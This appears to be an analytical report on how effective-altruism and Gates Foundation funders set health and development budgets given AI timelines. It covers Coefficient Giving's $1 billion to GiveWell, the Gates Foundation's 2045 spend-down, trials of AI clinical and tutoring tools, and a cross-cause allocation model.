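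The third factor was Good Ventures' own preference for spending faster, which Tuna and Moskovitz have long held. Coefficient recommends grants from their fortune, and the prospect of more money made it more willing to defer to them. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that the couple had committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said they were approaching the rate of giving this requires. She said AI safety had come to feel more urgent to her over the years, but global health felt no less urgent, particularly since major institutions had pulled back from it. Donors who feel both kinds of urgency would want to increase both budgets when they can afford to.

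AI probably influenced the decision more through money than through expectations about timelines, so the $1 billion is weak evidence that Coefficient based its health budget on short timelines. Its AI safety budget is better evidence of how seriously its staff take short timelines.

### From 2,000x to 1,000x

As part of the expansion, Coefficient Giving lowered the funding bar for its global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. This returned the bar to its 2022–23 level, which Open Philanthropy had doubled because of the loss of assets. A health grant now has to save a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, rather than every $50.

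Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for new grantmaking funds expresses the bar in terms of results. A fund that spends $100 million should either prevent about 20,000 deaths among children under five, at about $5,000 each, or raise the incomes of about 2.1 million people by 10% for ten years.

In December 2025, Coefficient estimated that 9x in GiveWell's units was worth about 2,000x in its own, so Coefficient's bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units. GiveWell's bar had fallen to 6x by then. If the conversion is right, the weakest grant GiveWell makes does about a third more good per dollar than the weakest health grant Coefficient makes. Coefficient sent so much of the new money to GiveWell mainly to narrow that gap.

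The conversion is quite uncertain. It includes what Coefficient Giving calls a "fudge factor", which allows for GiveWell's greater scepticism about speculative grants such as policy work. Coefficient set this at 1.18 in 2022. In a 2025 exercise, its estimates for its own grants came out roughly three times as high as GiveWell's, so it raised the factor to 1.6, giving equal weight to both teams. It also found that health makes up about 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not the 50% it had assumed. Because Coefficient gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does, this also raised the estimated value of GiveWell's grants. Together the changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better, although the programmes had not changed.

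If Coefficient had relied only on its own staff's estimates, its 1,000x bar would equal about 6.5x in GiveWell's units, and GiveWell's weakest grants would fall slightly short of it. If it had relied only on GiveWell's estimates, the bar would equal about 2.4x, and those grants would clear it easily. The case for sending GiveWell more money to bring the two organizations' bars together therefore depends on a compromise between their conflicting estimates.

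### Why the extra money goes to GiveWell

Coefficient Giving believes that GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than those of its own programmes. Open Philanthropy once used an η of 0.375 in the diminishing-returns formula for GiveWell's programmes. With that figure, lowering a bar from 8x to 6x multiplies the amount that a funder can usefully spend by about 2.15. With logarithmic returns, which Open Philanthropy assumed by default for its own grants, the same change multiplies it by about 1.33.

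The effect on Coefficient's budget is even larger because GiveWell has other donors. Suppose they give $500 million a year and Coefficient gives $175 million, for a total of $675 million. Multiplying the total by 2.15 brings it to about $1.45 billion. If the others don't give more, Coefficient has to supply about $950 million, more than five times its original contribution. That is close to the $1 billion it actually committed, though this could be a coincidence, since the value of η dates from 2021. The calculation still shows how a modest change in the bar can produce a very large change in one funder's budget.

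If Coefficient raises its funding bar again, as it did after 2022, its support for GiveWell is the part of its portfolio most likely to shrink. Coefficient says it could become a far larger or far smaller funder of GiveWell's recommendations in the coming years.

Coefficient also had a practical reason to keep its GiveWell commitment. Giving money to GiveWell takes little staff time, whereas Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its AI safety work. Cancelling the commitment would therefore have done little to speed up AI safety grants in 2026.

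Dalva nevertheless thinks giving GiveWell more was a mistake, because donations to causes such as AI and biosecurity have a much higher expected return over ten years. This objection is stronger for later years than for this one. A billion dollars spent on global health in 2026 won't be available in 2028, when Coefficient may have enough grantmakers to use it for AI safety. Coefficient would answer that far more money will have arrived by then, so the dispute depends on whether it does.

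### Two funders and one source of money

GiveWell received about 16% of its money from Coefficient in its 2025 reporting year. If its other donors give as much in 2026 as they did in 2025, Coefficient's $1 billion will make up about two-thirds of GiveWell's money. The two largest funders in effective altruism now depend heavily on the same fortune, and both are expanding because they expect new donors. A crash in AI shares could hurt GiveWell in two ways at once, by reducing what Good Ventures can give and by keeping the new donors away.

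AI safety depends even more on Coefficient. According to Moore, the share of effective giving going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Excluding Coefficient's giving, it fell from about 20% to 10%.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, objected to this concentration even before the July increase. Lewars, who advises major donors, argues that many charities have no other funder that could replace Coefficient or GiveWell if either withdrew. Lewars also thinks GiveWell could count as an extension of Coefficient rather than a counterweight to it, and therefore recommends that people who become rich from AI help build several new funders of similar size. Lewars discloses running a fund that could benefit from this advice.

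New funders would compete with existing ones for experienced grantmakers, and at first they would probably choose worse grants. Having more independent funders also raises the chance that one will fund a harmful project that all the others have rejected, which is a particular worry in AI safety. Lewars replies that perhaps a dozen funders who share their assessments would be safer than a single unchecked one. But several of the funders Lewars has in mind would belong to Anthropic's founders, so although they would add independent judgement, the field would remain just as exposed to the price of AI shares.

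Coefficient Giving acknowledged in July that the funding behind its decision might quite possibly never arrive. In September, it described the expected sum as the product of three very uncertain numbers: what the assets will be worth, how much of that will go to philanthropy in the near term, and how much of that philanthropy will support global health and wellbeing. If each turns out to be half of what Coefficient expects, the total will be an eighth of what it expects. It says it would rather act on today's information and correct its course later, and that it wants the field to depend less on any one funder, including itself.

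Open Philanthropy has misjudged a new source of money before. It forecast, "very wrongly" in Berger's words, that the Future Fund would give away tens of billions. While it expected that money, it approved some grants it later regretted, including one towards the purchase of Wytham Abbey, an Oxford event venue that it afterwards asked the owner to sell. But Berger argued that if none of a funder's grants look worse after its expected funding halves, it wasn't spending aggressively enough before. By that standard, some of the grants Coefficient makes at 1,000x should look too weak if the AI money doesn't arrive.

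Some grants would lose more of their value than others if new donors don't follow. Bednets bought in 2026 will prevent deaths either way, but organisations that Coefficient builds for future donors are a riskier use of the surge. *What if the third wave is a puddle* warns that charities may be preparing for far more money than will arrive, and calls the mood "the closest I’ve ever seen to a bubble".

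Coefficient is now seeking grantmaking funds and wants each to be able to spend at least $100 million over three to five years, much of it from other donors. It will choose the larger funds by May 2027. Without money from other donors, the funds would spend much less than they could. Even with it, they would still be spending in 2030 or later, and transformative AI may already have arrived by then on the short timelines that Oehlsen's team takes seriously.

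## Why is the Gates Foundation closing in 2045, and how much does AI explain?

In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation will close on 31 December 2045. In *My new deadline*, he expected the foundation to spend more than $200 billion by then, about twice what it gave away in its first 25 years. According to Fortune (2025), this includes the foundation's $77 billion endowment, future investment returns and most of Gates's remaining fortune, which was then just over $100 billion.

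A spend-down is a plan to give away a whole endowment by a set date. It doesn't have to change how a foundation divides its money between causes, and the Gates Foundation still spends about 70% of its budget on global health (Gates Foundation, 2026).

### The plan before 2025

Accounts of the earlier plan differ. *Gates Foundation To Spend $200bn Through 2045 When It Will Shut Down*, an AFP report published by Channels TV, says the foundation was to close 20 years after Gates's death, which would be about 2065 if he lives to 90. But Gates told Wallace-Wells (2025), in *The $200 Billion Gamble*, that the original intention was to spend everything within 50 years of both founders' deaths. Both accounts can be right if the founders shortened the period at some point.

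Gates had already moved away from either rule by 2022. GeekWire reported that he told a conference that year that the foundation planned to wind down in 25 years, or about 2047. He expected he and his former wife and co-founder, Melinda French Gates, would be around for most of that time to keep the foundation on track. By then, the foundation had also said it would raise its yearly giving from $6 billion to $9 billion by 2026. AI advanced very quickly over the next three years, but the foundation moved its closing date up by only about two years, to 2045.

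### The reasons Gates gives

Gates's announcement starts from a line by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, who wrote in 1889 that a man who dies rich dies disgraced. Gates didn't want people to say "he died rich" about him, and thought there were too many urgent problems to hold on to money that could help. He also believed the foundation could reach its goals sooner than he had once thought, especially if it invested more in its main programmes and gave its partners more certainty.

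The foundation aims to end preventable deaths of mothers and children, rid the next generation of deadly infectious diseases, and help hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. Gates expected the world to eradicate polio and Guinea worm within a couple of years. He hoped to add malaria and measles by 2045, but told Wallace-Wells that eradicating malaria in Africa wasn't even a ten-year goal. He estimated in NPR's *Here's why Bill Gates is giving away most of his remaining fortune* (2025) that developing cures for HIV and sickle cell disease that cost less than $100 might take 8 to 10 years, even at full speed.

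Gates gave other reasons in interviews. He told Wallace-Wells that a foundation meant to last for ever would have to limit its spending to about $6 billion a year instead of $9 billion. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *In His Own Words* (2025), he doubted that foundations 50 or 60 years old still follow their founders' intentions. He also expected there to be more rich people in future, who could pay for the needs of their own time. Coefficient Giving makes a similar argument about new donors, but Gates didn't link his to fortunes made from AI. He called 20 years "the right balance" between giving as much as possible and warning people well in advance that the money would end.

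Gates told NPR that the announcement had nothing to do with cuts in American aid. He said he had thought about it for several years and timed it for the foundation's 25th anniversary and the year he turned 70. His remarks in 2022, well before the 2025 cuts, support this. But the cuts did make the needs more urgent. Gates told Wallace-Wells that child deaths would probably rise from five million a year to six million, when they should have fallen to four million.

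### How much of the decision was about AI?

Gates does not mention AI in the part of the announcement where he explains the new date. He mentions it three times elsewhere: he uses it as an example of how fast technology is advancing, lists AI tools among the things American teachers need, and promises to keep supporting new uses of AI in health, education and farming.

AFP gave AI a bigger part in the explanation. It wrote that "urgency and opportunity" drove the change, as advances in AI increased the potential for human wellbeing while governments cut aid. The quoted phrase comes from the foundation's press release, which appears in Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years* (2025). There, the phrase introduces a sentence about progress in health since 2000, including the halving of child deaths.

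Gates talked about AI much more in his interview with Wallace-Wells. He described AI doctors for poor countries that would be better than what rich countries have now. He said he had to rely partly on AI to be certain of an incredible 20 years, which meant relying on the foundation's ability to get it into poor countries' health, farming and education systems at least a decade early. He called AI a "magic wand" and wished he didn't have to depend on it.

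One of Gates's answers resembles an argument from AI timelines. Asked why the founders had always meant the foundation to close, he said the world would change dramatically, and gave AI and politics as examples. He thought it silly to write goals for other people to interpret 50 years later. GiveWell's discount rate includes a similar allowance for unforeseen change. But Gates's answer is a reason not to plan for the distant future, and it doesn't favour 2045 over 2035 or 2055.

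AI therefore explains some of Gates's confidence that the foundation can reach its goals, but very little of the date.

### What Gates expects from AI

Gates has become more worried about AI since he set the deadline. In the summer of 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that AI's speed surprised even him and that he wondered whether people would have time to adjust. He was still fairly hopeful in January 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted his prediction of five difficult years for global health, followed within a decade by "a new era of unprecedented progress", which he expected AI to accelerate.

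By August, Gates was saying that AI should be the world's top priority. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), he wrote that AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or the worst source of injustice. In *Guest essay*, an abridged version of that essay, he expects AI to be substantially better than humans at many tasks soon, and robots to start competing with people for some physical work by the end of the decade. He thinks many jobs will disappear for good because AI can replace human thought.

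In an interview published that month, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), Gates said that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations. He was shocked that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become in some sense a better programmer than he was. He told GeekWire that he used to think losing control of AI was a problem for "many years from now", but was no longer convinced of that.

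He is much more optimistic about poor countries. He told GeekWire that AI would do more good than harm there, because doctors, teachers and farm advisers are so scarce, and that job losses would hit rich countries first. He expects that farmers in poor countries will soon get better advice than the richest farmers get today.

Gates doesn't seem to have published a date or a probability for transformative AI. But AI that replaced most thinking work and then much physical work would surely meet the definition, and he writes as if this could happen well before 2045.

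### Nine billion dollars a year

In January 2026 the foundation's board approved a budget of $9 billion, the largest in its history. This was a small increase from the previous year's $8.74 billion (Fortune, 2026), and it completed the plan from 2022. The board also capped running costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14% of the budget. Without the cap, the foundation expected running costs to approach 18% by the end of the decade. At the current budget, the difference leaves about $360 million a year more for grants. To stay under the cap, the foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030.

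Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, plans to hold the budget at $9 billion for five years whatever markets do, and then expects to increase it, according to Fortune (2026). He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that $9 billion was a minimum, and that the foundation would spend more if market returns were decent.

Spending $9 billion a year from 2026 through 2030 would total $45 billion. To reach $200 billion by 2045, the foundation would then have to spend an average of about $10.3 billion a year, and slightly more than half of the total would go out in 2036 or later. Inflation would reduce what the later money can buy, but the foundation may have much more than $200 billion to spend. Its endowment and Gates's fortune came to about $177 billion in 2025. A 5% annual return on that sum would be almost $9 billion, about as much as the foundation plans to spend each year through 2030,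 so the foundation and Gates could enter 2031 with nearly as much money as they had in 2025.

### Planning for transformative AI within ten years

The two-period model of spending extends to 20 yearly budgets. Suppose again that returns to spending are logarithmic (η = 1), so that higher investment returns are no reason to save a larger share. If nothing threatens the value of later spending, each year should get an equal share of today's $177 billion. The first year's budget is then $8.9 billion, and later budgets grow with the investments.

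Now suppose there is a chance h each year that transformative AI arrives and makes the remaining money useless. Each year's share of today's money should then be smaller than the previous year's by the fraction h, and the first year's budget, in billions of dollars, is

177 × h / (1 − (1 − h)^20)

| Forecast | Yearly chance of transformative AI (h) | First year's budget | Share of today's money for the first ten years |
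|---|---|---|---|
| No risk from AI | 0% | $8.9 billion | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2.1% | $10.7 billion | 55% |
| Ord | 5.6% | $14.5 billion | 64% |
| Even odds within ten years | 6.7% | $15.8 billion | 67% |

The foundation's $9 billion budget is very close to that of a funder that ignores AI. This is probably a coincidence, since the foundation chose the figure in 2022, but the comparison suggests that a funder with short timelines would spend considerably more now. The bottom row assumes that money always becomes useless when transformative AI arrives. If the chance of that is only 60%, the first year's budget falls from $15.8 billion to about $12 billion.

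The model leaves out practical limits. A foundation that is cutting staff would struggle to find enough good grants for another $3–7 billion a year, though it could give some of the money to large existing programmes such as Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries.

Gates could also reject the assumption that later money will lose its value. He told Wallace-Wells that AI is essentially free intelligence, but that markets will bring it to rich people first. If so, poor countries may still need donors after transformative AI arrives, and each dollar might buy more health because drugs and medical advice have become cheaper. A steady budget would then be consistent with short timelines. Holding the budget flat until 2030 is harder to reconcile with his belief that the most turbulent years are about to begin, unless the foundation has few good ways to spend more now.

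Short timelines could also change which grants the foundation chooses. Suzman told Devex that the foundation was trying to set concrete goals for 2045 and work back from them. A foundation planning for transformative AI by 2035 would need goals it could reach by then, and might spend more on delivering existing vaccines. Funding the search for an HIV cure would be harder to justify. If researchers need until 2035 to find a cure, and AI could find one soon afterwards, the foundation's money would bring it forward by only a few years. That could still save many lives, because HIV killed 630,000 people in 2023.

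The foundation appears to have published no model or scenario that uses AI timelines. Its best-known projection to 2045 is about health funding. Gates (2026) cited it in his January letter, warning that a 20% cut could lead to 12 million more child deaths by that year. In his February letter, *The road to 2045* (Gates Foundation, 2026), Suzman describes the closing date as "still a generation away". Ord forecasts that transformative AI will more likely than not arrive before then.

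### Objections to the deadline

Most published doubts about the deadline are that it is too soon. Wallace-Wells called the date "disconcertingly definitive" and said many people would think it a dangerous time for such news because governments were abandoning aid. Gates conceded that the announcement might seem badly timed. He also agreed in an Associated Press interview that the closure would leave a vacuum. He answered that 20 years is plenty of notice, other rich people will come along, and many of the diseases the foundation fights may be gone by then.

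That last answer depends on faster progress. Wallace-Wells pointed out that deaths before the age of five fell from 77 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 44 in 2015, but only to 37 by 2023. Gates blamed much of the slowdown on Africa's wars and debts, and insisted that the world could halve child deaths again in 20 years. By Gates's own figures, the yearly decline had slowed from 3.7% to 2.2%. Halving child deaths would take about 18 years at the faster rate and about 31 at the slower one, ending a decade after the foundation closes. Gates is counting on new tools, including AI, to make up the difference.

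Wallace-Wells doubted that AI would help much with delivery, since existing vaccines and seeds have often taken years to reach the people who need them. Gates gave the example of a farmer in a remote part of Africa who calls an AI adviser on a basic phone and gets advice in the local dialect. This reminded Wallace-Wells that in 2013, when Google planned to provide internet access from balloons, Gates had said a balloon overhead was little use to someone dying of malaria. Gates replied that markets alone wouldn't bring AI to poor countries, so a large funder like the foundation had to help. His example addresses the delivery problem better for farming advice than for vaccines, which still need refrigerators, vehicles and health workers.

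Money for those things is scarcer than when Gates set the deadline. In September 2026 the foundation pledged at least $1 billion over two years for AI tools. In an interview reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026), Suzman acknowledged that efficiency gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut.

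## Do AI-related health and development grants hedge across timelines?

The Gates Foundation's $1 billion pledge will pay for AI tools that health workers, teachers and farmers can use now. Coefficient Giving has started a much smaller effort to prepare poor countries for a world transformed by AI, for example by helping them test and approve new drugs faster. Funders can make both kinds of grants within health and development, without moving money to AI safety.

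A health or development grant doesn't hedge against short AI timelines just because it involves AI. If transformative AI arrives early, a health funder loses most on slow work such as vaccine research, so a hedge would need to do unusually well in that case.

### AI tools for clinics, schools and farms

In an early call for proposals, Grand Challenges, a programme the Gates Foundation supports, asked for projects using ChatGPT-4 or something equally capable. The commitments became much larger in 2026.

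| Announced | Funders | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Gates Foundation and OpenAI | $50 million | AI tools for 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda |
| February 2026 | Gates Foundation, Wellcome and Novo Nordisk Foundation | $60 million | Studies of whether AI health tools work in poorer countries |
| May 2026 | Gates Foundation and Anthropic | $200 million over four years | Health, drug research, education and farming |
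| September 2026 | Gates Foundation | At least $1 billion over two years | Health, education, farming and local languages |

Not all of these commitments are cash. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the $50 million for clinics as a mixture of funding, technology and technical support. Quartz (2026) reported that in the Anthropic partnership, the foundation supplies grants and expertise, while the company supplies engineers' time and credits for using its AI model, Claude. The September pledge may also include some of the earlier commitments, so adding the rows could count money twice.

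The $1 billion works out at about $500 million a year, a little under 6% of the foundation's budget. Suzman told Bishop that he expects the figure to grow. Pollard (2026) reported in *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* that the foundation concentrates on spreading AI's benefits and much less on safeguards. Its spending on AI for farmers is harder to separate out. The foundation also committed $1.4 billion at the COP30 climate summit, but according to Nation that money covers hardier crops as well as digital advice.

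These tools differ in how quickly they produce benefits. A second opinion in a clinic can help a patient the same week, and a weather forecast can help a farmer at the next harvest. But Anthropic also plans to use Claude to screen possible vaccines against diseases such as polio, and treatments for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Any vaccine or treatment found this way would need years of trials. If transformative AI arrived before the trials ended, newer systems might repeat the search much faster.

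### What the trials found

The Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026) cites a count of 86 randomised trials of AI in health between 2018 and 2023, only four of them in low- and middle-income countries. Two newer studies with Gates funding tested language models as a second opinion for clinicians who aren't doctors.

The larger study took place at Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. It tested AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes as they wrote them and suggest diagnoses and treatments. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and followed them for 14 days (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026).

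Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, they estimated that AI led to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. But the data were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial didn't show that patients did better with AI.

The clinicians' notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used AI. This may be why the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* has such a positive title. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), an earlier study at the same clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but reviewers also judged those errors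 from the records.

Some of the benefit may be too rare for a trial of this size to detect. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a clinician who says AI Consult caught a child's illness she would have missed. Agweyu's team calculated that detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

The tool also cost only about $0.04 per patient to run. If it prevents five failures per 1,000 patients, running it costs about $8 per failure prevented. That excludes the electronic records, computers and training the tool depends on, but it shows why a funder might reasonably pay for a small, uncertain effect.

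*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer gap between good notes and good care in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers with a three-year diploma saw 660 patients at two clinics. They wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated each patient. For 491 patients, the doctor also compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which.

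The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Outside doctors who read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI's advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. The health workers followed about a third of its recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought them closer to the doctor's plan.

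Evidence from schools is more encouraging. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google's LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial of a tutoring feature in Google's AI model, Gemini, with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes were randomly assigned to use it in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs, and teachers planned the lessons and led a discussion afterwards. Teachers in the other classes received the same training but taught as usual.

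Test scores in the Gemini classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. By the study's estimate, that is more than a year of typical progress. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, though an outside company wrote and ran the exams.

Stronger students gained more. In the trial, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained an estimated 0.45 or so, while one who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The average gain therefore greatly overstates the programme's value to a funder who cares most about students who are behind.

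The tutoring is largely a bet on long timelines, even though it uses AI and raised scores within weeks. Better mathematics scores matter mostly because they may lead to better jobs. A student who was 13 during the trial will be 26 in 2038, the year by which Ord gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. As with deworming, the benefit may add little to wages if AI does most office work by then.

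### Preparing for a world that AI has changed

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals under *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, offering $10–30 million in total. In the call, the funder acknowledges that "the vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth doesn't focus on transformative AI.

Coefficient describes several possible futures that could overlap. In one, AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, so the main obstacles become getting treatments approved and delivering them to poor people. In another, AI designs drugs quickly but does little to speed up laboratory work, clinical trials or manufacturing. Building trial sites and expanding regulators' capacity takes a long time, so countries would have to start before the new drugs exist.

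The possible economic outcomes vary more. Explosive growth could make it possible to end poverty quickly, though poor countries would not be guaranteed a share. AI could also close off the usual routes out of poverty. If it automates call centres and outsourced programming, and factories move back to rich countries, poor countries will have fewer jobs for young people and collect less of the wage tax that helps pay for health care and welfare.

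Coefficient's suggested grants follow from these futures. A researcher might receive less than $100,000 to work out which stages of drug development AI is least likely to speed up. A larger grant could pay for 12–18 months of research into how countries with weak tax offices could replace taxes on wages, or for a small team inside a government to redesign cash payments for people who lose work. Coefficient also suggests research on how cost-effectiveness models should change if AI is transformative, including how much weight they should give to health compared with income.

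When announcing the call, Coefficient programme officer Deena Mousa (2026) wrote that it wouldn't fund projects that use AI directly in health, education or agriculture, which Coefficient supports through its ordinary grants, or work on catastrophic risks, which falls under its AI safety programme. The call therefore covers futures in which AI changes the world abruptly but people survive.

Few others seem to be working on parts of this problem. Center for Global Development's *Fixer or Shaper?* (2026) notes that AI now comes up in most conversations about health systems, but that people have said little about what it means for health financing. Still, the call is small by Coefficient's standards, equal to at most 3% of the $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations in the same year. Coefficient Giving's joint grant with GiveWell for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo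 is at least nine times as large as the call.

Applications closed on 21 August. By early December, Coefficient appeared to have published no grants from the call. It publishes only selected grants, so it may have made some, and it had said that larger ones would take longer to review.

In September, Coefficient Giving (2026) announced a much larger project that overlaps with this work, a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which health programmes to keep as foreign aid falls. Coefficient's stated reason is the fall in aid, so the fund isn't evidence that it is acting on AI timelines. Still, a government that learns to pay for its own clinics will be better prepared if AI later cuts its tax revenue.

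### Do the funders call this hedging?

The Gates Foundation explains its AI grants in terms of fairness. Its *AI for Equity* describes the aim as making sure AI reaches people whom new technology often leaves out, and its *Principles guiding our work with AI* (October 2026) gives the same reason. The foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* presents the issue as "a present-tense choice" and not "a long-range prediction". A funder could accept this argument without any view on when transformative AI will arrive.

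Coefficient comes closer to describing a hedge. It says it doesn't know which future will happen and expects to make "differentiated bets responsive to different outcomes". But it doesn't say that these bets should make up for losses elsewhere in its portfolio. When commentators on philanthropy and AI discuss hedging, they usually mean a funder's investments, such as whether an AI safety funder should own AI shares. Calling these health and development grants a hedge is an outside interpretation.

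### Payoffs under early, late and no transformative AI

A table of hypothetical payoffs can test that interpretation. Suppose bednets do one unit of good per dollar whatever happens to AI. Vaccine research does twice as much if transformative AI arrives late or never, but nothing if it arrives within ten years. AI tools do more good the faster AI improves. Preparation is very valuable if AI arrives early, and half as valuable as bednets if it arrives late or never, because better trial sites and tax systems are useful anyway.

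| Spending | Early transformative AI | Late transformative AI | No transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine research | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| AI tools for clinics | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Preparation | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half research, half bednets | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half research, half AI tools | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Half research, half preparation | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

With these numbers, a funder of vaccine research can hedge by also funding preparation, because splitting the money between the two does about the same amount of good in every case. AI tools are a much weaker hedge. Compared with bednets, they do slightly more good if AI comes early and less good by the same amount if it never comes. Bednets are a safe choice but not a hedge, because they do no better when the research fails.

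A risk-neutral funder wouldn't pay extra for this steadiness, so the choice depends on expected value. If the chance of early AI is p, preparation beats bednets when

3p + 0.5(1 − p) > 1

which means p has to be more than 20%. The yearly hazard implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey gives about a 19% chance within ten years, so preparation would be very slightly worse than nets. Ord's forecast implies about 44%, which would make preparation 1.6 times as good.

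The result depends heavily on what early AI would be like. The payoff of 3 could be an average of two equally likely cases. In one, AI causes an upheaval that people survive, and preparation does six times as much good as nets. In the other, preparation achieves nothing, because AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich regardless. If early AI had only a one-in-six chance of causing the survivable upheaval, the average would fall to 1, and preparation would never beat nets.

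Even among short timelines, the arrival date matters, because a tax study that takes 18 months is only the start of a reform. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, most of this work will come too late, and if it arrives in 2060, people will have to redo much of it. Preparation is probably most useful if transformative AI arrives in the early or middle 2030s. A funder who expects it within two years would have more reason to buy bed nets or give cash.

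### Will the tools last, and would companies supply them anyway?

AI models change faster than researchers can test them. Patients joined the Kenyan trial between April and July 2025, but a journal didn't accept the results until June 2026. Agweyu's team call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably do better. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced the model with a newer version during the trial.

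This objection applies more to the evidence than to the grants. A clinic can switch to a better model without replacing its computers or patient records, and a collection of recordings in a local language can help train many models. These should stay useful longer than an app built around one model. The $50 million for African clinics is $50,000 per clinic, enough to pay for 1.25 million AI consultations at each one at the Kenyan price, so running the model is unlikely to be the main expense.

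But better models may not fix what went wrong in the trials. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged about 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in fewer than 20% of cases, and the experts thought their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified in 72%. In Nigeria, when researchers gave the model the symptoms doctors had recorded, its advice improved only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and doctors. These results suggest that clinics also need better training and supervision.

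Another objection is that AI companies would supply the tools without charitable money. Google helped run the tutoring trial, and many clinicians already use chatbots informally. If a company would have brought a tool to the same clinic two years later, the grant only adds two years of use. If half of the good that AI tools do under early AI would have happened anyway, their payoff in the table falls from 1.5 to 0.75. That is below the payoff for bednets, so the tools would no longer be a hedge.

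Anthropic, like Gates, describes the work as a way to bring AI to areas that "markets alone" won't reach. This is plausible for a rural clinic with no computer or a language with little written text, but less so for a chatbot that already works on an ordinary phone. A funder can respond by paying mainly for records, devices, language data and independent trials, which companies have less reason to provide.

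### Grants that rise and fall with AI

In the table, AI tools do the least good if AI stalls, and Coefficient and the new donors it expects would probably have less to give in that case too. Paying for AI tools would therefore make a health funder more dependent on AI progress, whereas bednets would still work if AI stalled.

The supply of bednets is becoming more closely tied to AI. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient promised the charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments in October. The number of nets this promise buys will depend on whether the companies Coefficient invested in succeed, though each net will protect a child equally well whatever happens to AI.

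## What happens when AI risk is put into a cross-cause allocation model?

Unlike Coefficient Giving, Rethink Priorities (2026), the think tank that reviewed GiveWell's discount rate, has published a precise formula for dividing money between causes. In May it launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The fund's model includes an AI-risk discount, a percentage cut to the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk. A companion tool, Donor Compass, lets anyone run a version of the model with their own assumptions.

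Rethink Priorities estimates that in 2025 only 2% of effective altruism's research on priorities compared specific programmes across causes. The rest compared whole causes or looked for the best programmes within a single cause.

### How the model scores a fund

Rethink Priorities first estimates what extra money achieves at each fund, in units that suit its cause. For health funds, it counts years of life saved, years of disability averted and income gains. For animal funds, it counts years of suffering averted for chickens, fish, shrimp and other invertebrates. For catastrophic-risk funds, it counts the expected years of human life saved by making a disaster less likely.

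The estimates go into a grid with six time periods, from the first five years to more than 500 years away, and eight risk profiles. The risk-neutral profile uses the average outcome. Others give less weight to the most optimistic outcomes or more weight to possible harm.

A worldview turns this grid into a single score. In the launch version, each worldview had its own moral weights, time weights, risk profile and AI-risk discount. Before the discount, each type of benefit adds

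moral weight × the sum over all periods of (benefit in that period × weight of that period)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* scores GiveWell's fund using data from March. The fund's life-saving benefit is 11,706 in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten and 65 after that. Weighted by 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 respectively, these benefits add about 12,900 to the fund's score. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the score to about 20,000.

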